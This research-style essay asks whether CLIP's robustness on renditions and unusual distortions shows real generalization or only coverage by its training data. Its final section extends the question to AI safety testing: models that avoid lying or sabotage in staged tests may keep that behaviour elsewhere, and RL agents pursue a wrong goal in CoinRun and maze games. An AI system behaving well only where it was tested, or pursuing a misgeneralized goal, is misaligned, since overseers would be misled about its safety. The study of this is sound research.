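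Information theory gives the objection a more exact form. Let D be the generator's training data, G the trained generator, S its synthetic images and T whatever one wants to learn about, such as the look of drawn lions. If S depends on D only through G, the data processing inequality gives

I(S; T) ≤ I(D; T),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, use this argument to question a surprising result, in which a model trained on synthetic images beat CLIP trained on all of LAION-2B. The synthetic images were chosen for the test tasks, whereas LAION-2B was not. A fair comparison would choose real images from LAION-2B for the same tasks.

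They compared synthetic and retrieved images by fine-tuning CLIP on each. They retrieved real images from LAION-2B by searching for captions that contained a category name or for image-caption pairs whose CLIP embeddings were close to the name's, then removed copies of the test images. The difference was clearest in recognizing aircraft models, where CLIP's features gave 64.9% accuracy before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 synthetic images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved ones. It took about 500,000 synthetic aircraft images to match 15,000 real ones, and adding synthetic images to the retrieved ones lowered accuracy. On the other four tasks, retrieved images did at least as well as synthetic ones.

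Part of the reason is that the generator gets details wrong, such as the number of engines on an Airbus A320. Newer generators don't necessarily solve this. Li, Shi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 did about as well as version 1.5 for broad categories but much worse for bird species. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) suggests that newer models make individual images more realistic but produce less variety overall. It measures variety by the fraction of real images that have at least one synthetic image nearby, which is close to counting the s_test values above a threshold.

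Geng and colleagues include no renditions in their five tasks and leave robustness to future work. The errors that hurt accuracy on aircraft may matter less for a sketch of a lion, which needs only a few recognizable features. The equivalent test for renditions would compare synthetic sketches with the same number of real sketches retrieved from LAION-2B. Real sketches would be a strong baseline, since adding real renditions to LAION-Natural restored CLIP's accuracy.

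The inequality should also be applied with care, because the synthetic images can contain information that is not in LAION-2B. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, which was trained on OpenAI's private images, and Geng and colleagues used a language model to write the prompts. Even images that add no information can still be more useful for training, since a small network may learn more easily from 1,000 clear sketches of lions than from two billion mixed images that include them.

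A generator might also produce combinations that its training data lack. If LAION-2B had plenty of saxophones and woodcuts but no woodcut of a saxophone, a good generator could still make one. Geng and colleagues propose generating such missing combinations, and cite early signs that generators combine concepts better than classifiers trained on the same data. A classifier trained on the generated images would have the combination in its training data, so the compositional generalization would have taken place in the generator.

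### When augmentation would be evidence of generalization

Whether an augmented model generalizes depends on what counts as its training data. Here, that has to include both the 79,434 paintings used to create Stylized-ImageNet and the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, because they contributed to the augmented images. A gain on sketches supports generalization from photographs only if none of these sources contains sketches or close substitutes for them.

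DeepAugment comes closest to meeting this condition. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it also works when the networks that distort the photographs are untrained, with random weights, so they can't supply anything learned from drawings. Some of the distorted photographs might still happen to look like renditions, with flattened colors or exaggerated edges. A distance like the one Mintun and colleagues use could help settle whether they do.

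Style transfer could pass a similar test if it improved a network's performance on real sketches using styles taken only from photographs, as in Mummadi and colleagues' variant. For synthetic images, one could replace Stable Diffusion with a generator that was trained only on photographs and uses a text encoder never trained on images, such as the one Ren and colleagues built. If its images raised accuracy much more on sketches than on photographs, the difference could hardly come from drawings in the generator's training data.

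## Test images the web does not already contain

Removing a domain from the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions, means training a new model from scratch. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose training data are private. Researchers working with a finished model have instead invented kinds of images that the web should not contain, or selected existing test images that the model handles badly. Others make the model forget a domain before testing it. These approaches take much less compute than retraining, but each depends on showing that the test is unfamiliar to the model.

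### Distortions designed to be absent from the web

The usual test of robustness to distortion is ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression artifacts to ImageNet's test photographs. A model trained only on clean photographs first meets these distortions in the test. A web collection, however, already includes out-of-focus snapshots and heavily compressed files. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar images. They therefore built LAION-C from six artificial distortions that they expected to be very rare online:

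- Mosaic divides a photograph into tiles and replaces each with another picture of similar average color.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the color channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto it.
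- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

LAION-C uses 273 ImageNet test photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Each photograph appears with every distortion at five intensities, which gives 131,040 images. With so few categories, people can take the same test as the models, and random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. The objects are familiar, so LAION-C tests only whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar distortion.

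### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is the search described above, which shows that ImageNet-C's distortions are common online but is much weaker evidence that LAION-C's are not. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the team based its glitch distortion on a public program for making glitch art. A collection of 400 million images could contain many examples of both.

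Another reason is difficulty. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays near or above 60% even at high intensities, while accuracy on LAION-C falls much further. But the LAION-C team chose this difficulty by setting the top intensity of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. At the top intensity of Stickers, the patches cover about 92% of the object. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by making their new corruptions as difficult as the usual ones.

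The last reason is that the FID between LAION and LAION-C is about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. As with sketches, a large FID doesn't rule out thousands of close matches in LAION, and the CLIP encoder used to compute it may produce unreliable embeddings for images it can't recognize. Searching LAION for the nearest neighbors of each distorted image would be a more direct test.

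### People and models on the same images

Nineteen students each classified 600 images in a laboratory, for a total of 11,400 judgments. They saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The team also tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. These are average accuracies over the five intensities, with the best score from the 16 vision models that the team reports in detail:

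| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model overall, EVA-G, averaged 67.5%. The best people averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet 19.9%. Li and colleagues regard this result as a reversal, since people had far outperformed models on distorted images a few years earlier. If the models never trained on these distortions, their scores are good evidence that they can generalize.

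The human figures come from a small sample. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is a composite of at least three students, each the best of about six. The models' lead comes almost entirely from the last three distortions in the table. On the first three, the strongest model, EVA02-L, averaged 63.3%, compared with 64.0% for the best people.

Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide most of the object but leave scraps of background visible. Li and colleagues suspect that models use these scraps, as when a little water suggests a boat. People and models do make rather different mistakes. The team measured this with error consistency,

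κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance, so agreement on 70% gives κ = 0.38. Between people and models, κ ranged from about 0 to 0.4. A model that names a boat from the water around it has coped with the distortion, but it may not have recognized the boat.

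LAION-C's distortions were meant to be unfamiliar relative to LAION, but the two best models learned from other collections of roughly 30 and 38 million images. Their pretraining hid patches of each image and had the model fill them in, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with occlusion. The Stickers scores fit this idea, since the four vision models pretrained this way scored between 35% and 53%, while none of the other 12 exceeded 25%. Hidden patches resemble pasted ones, so this may be another case of augmentation adding coverage. It can't be the whole explanation, because two of those four models scored only about 12% on Geometric Shapes.

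It is also unclear what counts as unfamiliar to a person. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people have no finite, controlled training set. The students had presumably looked through blinds and fences all their lives. Xu and colleagues instead place distortions on a scale of human difficulty,

Δ = (l̄_d − l̄_u)/s_u,

where l̄_d and l̄_u are people's mean accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, on a logit scale, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. This makes blur and low contrast comparable, but it measures how hard a distortion is for people, which is a different question from whether a model has trained on it.

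### What training on the distortions adds

To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to be recognized, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions applied. ViT-H is a large CLIP model that had already been trained on LAION-2B and then on labeled ImageNet images.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
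| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

At the top intensity of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on undistorted photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, so better classification in general doesn't explain the gains. The starting figures for Stickers and Geometric Shapes are uncertain, because the team's results for the separate intensities average about 45% and 12%, which doesn't match the table. The other four distortions don't have this discrepancy.

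According to the table, ViT-H averaged 57% before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards, so it had about 65% of its eventual accuracy without any deliberate training on the distortions. CLIP trained only on photographs had kept roughly half its accuracy on renditions. The two fractions aren't strictly comparable, because LAION-C has only 16 categories and the fine-tuning used exactly the distortions in the test. In both cases, though, the model did far better than chance without exposure, and exposure raised its accuracy much further.

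The gains from fine-tuning are probably also the best evidence that most of the distortions were new to the model. If ViT-H had already learned from many pictures like Vertical Lines, fine-tuning on more of them should have helped much less. Luminance Checkerboard is the doubtful case, because the model scored 88.2% on it before fine-tuning. The model may have generalized well, or the web may contain plenty of pictures with similar contrasts of light and shadow.

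### Splitting benchmarks by what pretraining already handles

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted existing test images. They studied methods that fine-tune CLIP on images in several styles and test it on a style left out of the fine-tuning. CLIP may already have learned that style from the web, so the method may contribute little to a good result.

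The team compared two ways of predicting whether a fine-tuned model would classify an image correctly. One was the image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in LAION-400M. The other was alignment, the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of its correct label, measured before fine-tuning. Nearest-neighbor similarity predicted accuracy only weakly, while accuracy ranged from almost zero for images with the lowest alignment to nearly perfect for those with the highest. The earlier finding that similarity predicts accuracy still stands, because it concerned CLIP without fine-tuning.

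Teterwak and colleagues then split five standard datasets at an alignment of 0.21, the point where accuracy began to climb. They discarded images below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and images above 0.4, which often contained the label as text. They call the remaining images above the split "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining". CLIPood, the best single fine-tuning method overall, averaged 84.7% on in-pretraining images and 57.1% on out-of-pretraining ones.

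Many images in the lower group are hard for any model. Even a reference model fine-tuned on the test style fell in accuracy, from 91.0% to 75.8%. The gap between CLIPood and this reference model is therefore more informative, and it grew from 6.3 to 18.7 points. Much of that growth comes from a dataset of wildlife-camera photographs. On the other four datasets, the gap grew from 0.4 to 7.6 points.

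Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP has already learned. Their results are slightly more favorable than that, since CLIPood improved on unmodified CLIP by 9.0 points in the lower-alignment group and 5.7 in the higher-alignment group. However, the comparison favors CLIPood because images chosen for CLIP's poor alignment leave more room for improvement.

The group names are misleading if the question is what CLIP itself can generalize to. Alignment roughly measures whether CLIP already recognizes an image, so using the split to show that CLIP fails on unfamiliar images would be circular. The researchers make no assumption about how CLIP came to recognize an image. An "out-of-pretraining" image might have a near-duplicate in LAION with an unhelpful caption, and an "in-pretraining" image might be of a kind that CLIP never trained on but recognizes anyway.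 The researchers also found that images with low alignment often show a small object in a busy scene, such as a car in front of historic buildings.

### Making a model forget a domain

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* used unlearning on DomainNet's styles, which lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches but hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, as described earlier. Accuracy also fell by 4.2 points on average over 33 test sets that exclude DomainNet, so the forgetting was both too narrow and too broad. The method may not suit the task, because it adapts a technique for forgetting a chosen set of training examples. Ahmed et al. (2026) note in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* that "domain" in that technique does not refer to a visual style.

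*Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a method for making models forget visual styles. It is meant for cases such as self-driving, where a car should not mistake a cartoon car on a billboard for a real one. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026) examined whether the forgetting extends to objects not used in the unlearning. They made CLIP models forget one of four DomainNet styles, using images from only a quarter of the categories, and then tested the models on all the categories.

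| Method | Style to forget | Styles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the weights most sensitive to the style | 55.6% | 77.7% |
| The 2025 method | 14.6% | 24.5% |
| Udupa and colleagues' method | 34.0% | 75.0% |

The simple method in the first row left the style largely recognizable, although it lowered accuracy on that style to 18.0% when it could use every category. The 2025 method seems to have made the model forget the style, but it reduced accuracy on the other styles almost as much. The new method balances forgetting one style and preserving the others better, but making the model forget sketches still lowered its accuracy on ImageNet's photographs from 63.4% to 48.8%.

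Unlearning also has a more basic problem that better forgetting wouldn't solve, because these methods train a model to get the unwanted images wrong. For example, Udupa and colleagues push the embedding of an unwanted image toward images of unrelated objects. A model that had never trained on sketches would still apply what it knew from photographs, and CLIP trained on LAION-Natural recognized about 18% of renditions in this way. A test of generalization has to measure that remaining accuracy, but unlearning is meant to remove it too. Testing on sketches that the unlearning didn't use avoids this, but then the model may not have forgotten the style at all, as with ImageNet-Sketch. One could check the approach by unlearning renditions from a CLIP model trained on LAION-200M and comparing its errors with those of the LAION-Natural model.

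### Proving that a test is unseen

LAION-C and its code are public, so later models may have trained on its images or on similar ones. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on them except for analysis, but a web crawler may collect them anyway. A high score from a model released in 2026 would so be weaker evidence of generalization than the same score from one released in 2025. The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are private, so outsiders couldn't check even their original results for this kind of overlap.

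A model cannot have trained on test images that are new and unpublished. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of generated robot videos, consists entirely of new, unpublished clips, which prevents sample contamination. Domain contamination remains possible because a new clip can look much like older ones, and the benchmark's starting scenes and instructions come from public datasets.

When a likely source of training data is public, researchers can search it for copies of the test images, but the result depends on the encoder used to compare them. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, 2026) looked for very close matches between a medical test set and a public collection of medical images. It found matches for 19.8% of the test images with one version of the SigLIP encoder and 4.2% with another.

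Some methods look for signs of memorization in the model's answers instead. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open models on popular benchmarks and found that existing detectors missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. Their own method makes controlled changes to the test items, and the contaminated models did badly on the changed versions.

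Visual illusions show why such changes are useful. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini reached 97.2% on geometric and spatial illusions, although models as a whole remained well behind people. Famous illusions and their explanations are common on the web, so a model can answer correctly from memory. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known illusions so that the familiar answer became wrong. Of 15 models, GPT-5 ranked second on control pictures that tested vision alone but last on the altered illusions. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from fourth to eleventh. Both models detected the changes in the controls, so poor perception doesn't explain their lower rankings on the altered illusions.

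New tasks can also be hard for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that require repeated looking, such as counting connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Models that can't search a picture step by step would fail these problems even if they had trained on many similar pictures. Researchers could separate the two causes by training a model on similar pictures, without the problems, and checking whether its score improves.

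## When does robustness count as genuine generalization?

Researchers who accept the same measurements still disagree about what to call them. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more generalizable features. A year later, the same five researchers and two others wrote that CLIP's robustness on the standard tests is often "an artifact of overlapping domain data". Part of this change comes from a better experiment, and the rest comes from what "generalization" is taken to mean. The 2023 paper notes that researchers use "OOD generalization", "robustness" and "generalization" interchangeably, while the later paper reserves "OOD generalization" for domains wholly absent from training.

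### The skeptical argument, step by step

The case against CLIP has three premises and a conclusion:

1. CLIP does well on renditions, far better than models trained on ImageNet.
2. CLIP trained on millions of renditions.
3. Without renditions in its training data, CLIP's accuracy on them collapses.
4. Therefore, CLIP's success on renditions is coverage and not generalization.

CLIP does well on renditions, and the LAION data used to train some CLIP models contain millions of them. OpenAI's training data are private, but it is safe to infer that they also contain millions of renditions.

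Premise 3 is too strong in claiming that accuracy collapses. CLIP trained on photographs alone still scored about 18% on renditions, about 60 times what random guessing would give. Most of its lead over ImageNet-trained models did disappear, so the premise would be true if it were about that lead.

A bigger problem is that the step to the conclusion assumes success on a kind of image can't be generalization if the model succeeds only because it trained on that kind. Applied consistently, this assumption would rule out almost everything we normally call generalization. A classifier trained on ImageNet without any pictures of dogs couldn't name a dog, but when an ordinary classifier recognizes a dog it has never seen before, people still count that as generalization.

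It is also hard to say how much of a score is due to coverage, because photographs and drawings in the training data reinforce each other. In an invented example, a model scores 40% on drawings after training on both, 18% after training on photographs alone and 15% after training on drawings alone. Removing the drawings lowers the score by 22 points and removing the photographs lowers it by 25, so more than half the score could be attributed to either. Something like this probably happens in CLIP, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

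A narrower conclusion avoids both problems. CLIP trained on renditions such as sketches, so its score on them doesn't measure how well it would recognize them if it had trained on photographs alone. This follows from premise 2 without any retraining, and it holds even if CLIP would have done just as well without them. The retraining experiment was needed to find out that CLIP would have done much worse.

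### Four senses of generalizing

Much of the disagreement goes away once "generalize" comes with a statement of what the model generalizes to. An ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION gets a different verdict in each of four senses:

| Generalizing to | Example | Verdict on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| New images of a familiar kind | A new sketch of a dog, after training on other sketches of dogs | Yes |
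| A new pairing of object and style | A sketch of a dog, after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things | Probably, but unreliably |
| An unseen style | A sketch, after training on photographs only | Weakly, judging by CLIP models retrained on photographs |
| An unseen kind of shift | A photograph broken into mosaic tiles, for a model that has only met changes of style | Scores on sketches can't settle it |

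The evidence for generalization is strongest for new images of a familiar kind, since CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches even when its training data lacked the images most similar to them. A model that recognizes new sketches has learned something about sketches, which is generalization in the sense statisticians have always used.

The conclusion about new pairings is based on the smaller models that Kempf and colleagues trained, so it is unknown how much ordinary CLIP relies on this ability.

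Skeptics usually have in mind generalization to a style the model has not seen in training. Testing this requires a model trained on photographs. Such models do much better on paintings than on quick drawings, so whether CLIP can generalize to an unseen style depends on the style.

Images can differ from ordinary photographs in style, viewpoint, digital distortion and other ways, each of which is a kind of shift. A model trained on many styles might learn to ignore style and so cope with a new one, but this wouldn't prepare it for a chair seen from below. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of web sources supports treating kinds of shift separately. The strange distortions in LAION-C are a more direct test of generalization, provided they were new to the models.

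These senses aren't steps of increasing difficulty. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, a new pairing was sometimes slightly harder than an entirely new style. A model that generalizes in one sense therefore won't necessarily do so in another that seems less demanding.

### Is recognizing a new sketch enough?

The most direct reply to the skeptic is that recognizing a new sketch is still generalization, whatever else was in the training data. The 2023 paper comes closest to defending this view, but it makes no claim about performance on a domain absent from training.

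The skeptic can grant all of this and answer that a score earned by coverage doesn't predict performance where coverage ends. Let q be the share of a user's images that are of kinds the model trained on, a_c the model's accuracy on those images and a_u its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

A = q · a_c + (1 − q) · a_u.

A benchmark that contains only covered images estimates a_c but gives no information about a_u, which can be nearly as high or close to zero. In the extreme case, quick drawings, one of Kempf and colleagues' models was right about half the time on objects it had seen in that style and less than 2% of the time on other objects. If half of a user's quick drawings showed the other objects, accuracy would fall to about 26%, and testing only on objects the model had seen in that style would not reveal the drop.

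The skeptic's answer is logically correct, but the problem is usually less severe than it is for quick drawings. The drop is much smaller for ordinary sketches, so researchers have to measure a_u case by case.

### Users who never leave the covered domains

A practical person might reply that none of this matters if q stays close to 1. Someone who sorts product photographs and clip art for an online shop needs a model that recognizes both, and it is even better if the model learned each from examples. Mayilvahanan and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend a mixture of photographs and renditions to practitioners, who can often add examples of whatever their training data lacks.

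Such a user doesn't need to know what the model was trained on. A random sample of the shop's images will contain covered and uncovered kinds in the right proportions, so accuracy on the sample estimates A directly. This is a good reason to use CLIP, and the skeptic has no reason to reject it.

But this is a poor defense of calling CLIP robust. People want robustness for when their images change, which is when q may fall and the old sample stops being representative. Rare cases are a problem even when the images don't change. A kind of image that makes up one in 1,000 will appear about once in a sample of 1,000, which is too few to estimate accuracy on it, and an average over the whole sample will hide any failure on it. The training data must also cover pairings of style and object. A shop's model may have trained on plenty of clip art and still do badly on clip art of a new product.

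### Accuracy that remains without renditions

The other reply is that CLIP scored 18% on renditions after training on photographs. This is well above chance, so the accuracy must come partly from something that photographs and renditions share. The skeptics accept this, and Kempf and colleagues describe CLIP's generalization as weak rather than absent.

Drawings that the filter missed may explain part of the 18%, but the skeptic's stronger argument is that ImageNet-trained models show much the same transfer. Training on tens of millions of varied web photographs apparently didn't give CLIP a new ability to recognize objects despite changes in style, which is the ability that made its original scores so impressive.

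Whether the transfer counts as "real" or "weak" depends on the comparison, since it is large compared with chance but ordinary compared with ImageNet models. Kempf and colleagues leave open how far the remaining gap could close without near-duplicates of the test images. Many researchers have human performance in mind, which is a more demanding comparison.

### Do people need training to recognize drawings?

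Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose renditions partly because people interpret abstract depictions easily. But most people grow up with picture books, cartoons and road signs, so an adult's skill with drawings, like CLIP's, may come from having seen similar images. Using humans as the standard for generalization therefore requires evidence from people who have seen few pictures.

The classic study, *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962), describes one boy whose parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. His parents kept pictures away from him as far as they could and never named one in his hearing. This became impractical when he was 19 months old. He saw a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog", and he pointed at a picture on his high chair and said "baby".

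The researchers then handed him 21 pictures of objects such as a car, a shoe and a key. With one exception, he saw the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't name the drawing by remembering the photograph. Two judges who had not been in the room listened to the recordings and tried to identify the objects he had been shown from a list of eight names. The probability of doing as well as they did on the line drawings by guessing was well under 1%, although Hochberg and Brooks suspected that the judges had sometimes heard "thank you" as "shoe".

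The boy had still seen billboards along the roads and a Japanese print on a wall, and he had accidentally glimpsed picture books or baby-food labels six times. In the terms used for CLIP, his experience had slight domain contamination, but the pictures came without captions. Hochberg and Brooks concede that a child who had never seen any picture might have failed, though they think it improbable. They argue that the boy must have had an unlearned tendency to treat lines on paper like the edges of real surfaces.

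This is impressive evidence that a learner can go from recognizing objects to recognizing their outlines without instruction, but it comes from one child and a handful of very familiar objects. CLIP had to choose among hundreds of names for pictures in many styles, so its 18% can't be compared with the boy's performance. A fairer comparison would test a CLIP model trained on photographs with the same cards, and have it choose among words a toddler knows.

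### People who grew up with few pictures

Evidence from adults is more mixed. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, collected anecdotes from missionaries and other travelers in Africa. In some, people pieced a picture together slowly, finding a nose, then a mouth, then an eye. In another, an audience fled from a projected elephant. In more systematic tests, adults from remote villages rarely chose the wrong toy animal to match a picture of a lion, but picked at random when the photograph showed a kangaroo. Familiarity with the object evidently mattered more than familiarity with pictures.

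Depth was harder to perceive. Many people shown a drawing of a hunter, a nearby antelope and a distant elephant did not see the elephant as farther away, and this difficulty persisted through most levels of education. So people may recognize the things in a picture without training but still have to learn how pictures represent space.

Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, tested nine Pirahã adults, members of an Amazonian hunter-gatherer people with little exposure to photographs, drawings or writing. The researchers blurred photographs of local animals and people and reduced them to pure black and white, then asked participants to point to an eye or a person. These are the results for the Pirahã and for eight American adults:

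| Task | Pirahã | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 90.3% | 100% |
| Black-and-white version, seen first | 22.5% | 72.5% |
| Black-and-white version missed at first, now beside the photograph | 31.6% | 100% |

A further group scored 94.2% when the researchers cropped the two versions differently, so the Americans weren't just pointing to the same spot on both cards. The Pirahã knew the animals better than the Americans did, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap either. Yoon and colleagues suggest that people who live among pictures acquire a "perceptual literacy" that helps them read degraded images.

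That explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation between two groups that differ in many ways. The researchers also picked images that they found easy after seeing the photograph, which favored viewers with similar experience. Black-and-white images of this kind also differ from line drawings, because they can turn the edge of a shadow into a false outline, whereas an artist draws the outlines that matter.

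The ability to recognize badly degraded pictures takes years to develop, as does experience with American-style pictures. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* reports that unaided recognition of such images rises from 26% at ages four to five to 63% in adults. Brain maturation could explain the improvement in children, but not the Pirahã results, because those participants were adults with mature visual systems. Human performance seems to depend partly on coverage too, at least for badly degraded pictures.

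### Robustness per image seen

Even if people and models both benefit from experience, one may need more of it than the other. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, along with adults and neural networks. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and participants then pointed to one of 16 categories. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white. Others were distorted to look, as the experimenters told the children, as if they had been left in the rain.

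Children aged four to six already did better on the distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Networks that match adults have usually trained on far more, from 14 million to 3.6 billion images. Huber and colleagues estimated how many images children take in and concluded that children need relatively little data to become robust. They also found that children, like adults, rely on shape much more than texture, which should also help them recognize drawings.

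The estimate depends on how one divides continuous vision into images. Counting one image per second gives 60 times as many as counting one per minute. The researchers also used only pictures that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments, which favors people in the comparison. More importantly for the dispute about CLIP, they tested noise and distortion rather than drawings. Drawings would have been a poor test of untrained ability anyway, because most four-year-olds have seen plenty of picture books.

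The human evidence therefore supports a fairly modest standard, because it shows only that some people can recognize simple pictures of familiar things with very little experience of pictures. It doesn't show that anyone can read every artistic style without training, or that photographs alone should be enough for CLIP. Toddlers walk around objects, pick them up and watch them move against their backgrounds, which may teach them where an object's edges are, whereas CLIP gets one still view at a time, with a caption.

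## What the findings imply for predicting how AI goals and safety behavior generalize

CLIP's high scores on sketches were poor evidence of how it would do in a style it had never trained on. A similar doubt applies to safety tests in which developers put a language model in staged situations and check whether it lies, sabotages work or helps with crimes. Good behavior in these tests may mean that the model tends to behave well generally, or only that its training data covered similar situations.

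Some researchers reach this conclusion from experiments on agents and language models rather than image classifiers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on scenarios like the test can suppress bad behavior in those scenarios but leave it largely intact elsewhere. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) name insufficient coverage as one of two reasons safety training may fail.

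Applying the CLIP findings to safety relies on an analogy. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* draws a similar one. A network trained only on ordinary forks is likely to misjudge a fork with two or six tines, so the post recommends adding such edge cases to the training data, and doing the same for safety. But the CLIP experiments measured whether a model recognizes objects, not what an agent tries to achieve. Agents in simple video games provide a closer test of how goals generalize.

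### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward, and only the coin gave a reward. The 100,000 training levels all differed, but the coin was always at the right end. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

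The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. "Goal" here describes behavior and implies nothing about what the agent wants. To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, the definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where p_agt averages over agents that pursue various goals and p_dev over policies that pursue none. If this holds and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized. Langosco and colleagues computed the two values only for artificial paths in a small grid world. A path toward the goal's old location came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, and one that wandered at random with a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

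CoinRun resembles the experiments on new pairings of object and style. In training, the agent had seen coins and the middle of levels, but never a coin in the middle of a level. It might have failed to recognize the coin there, or recognized it but attached no value to it. The second explanation has some support, because the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward gave much higher estimates near the end of a level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

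Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the error, and larger shares reduced it further.

Raw scores in this game can overstate how well an agent pursues the coin, because an agent that just runs to the right often hits it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, only 3.63 points above a comparison rate. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

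Training doesn't have to include every coin position. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Training in mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese somewhere in a region at the upper right of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

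### How many telling cases training needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare cases matter so much. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall short on the right one by more than some amount C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that no agent can lose more than 1 on a level. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels, so

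average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α.

Real training stops short of perfection. If it can end with any agent within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with this one. For example, the agent qualifies if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the allowed loss is 0.02. If every level after training is distinguishing and C is 0.9, the agent can then lose more than 0.9 on average.

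This proves that the failure is possible, not that it will happen. The team checked how often it does in three maze games, by raising the share of distinguishing levels until ordinary training produced the right behavior:

| Intended goal | Wrong goal that usually works in training | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where the cheese usually is | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish that usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
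| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Even in CoinRun, a smaller share might have worked, since Langosco and colleagues tested none between zero and 2%.

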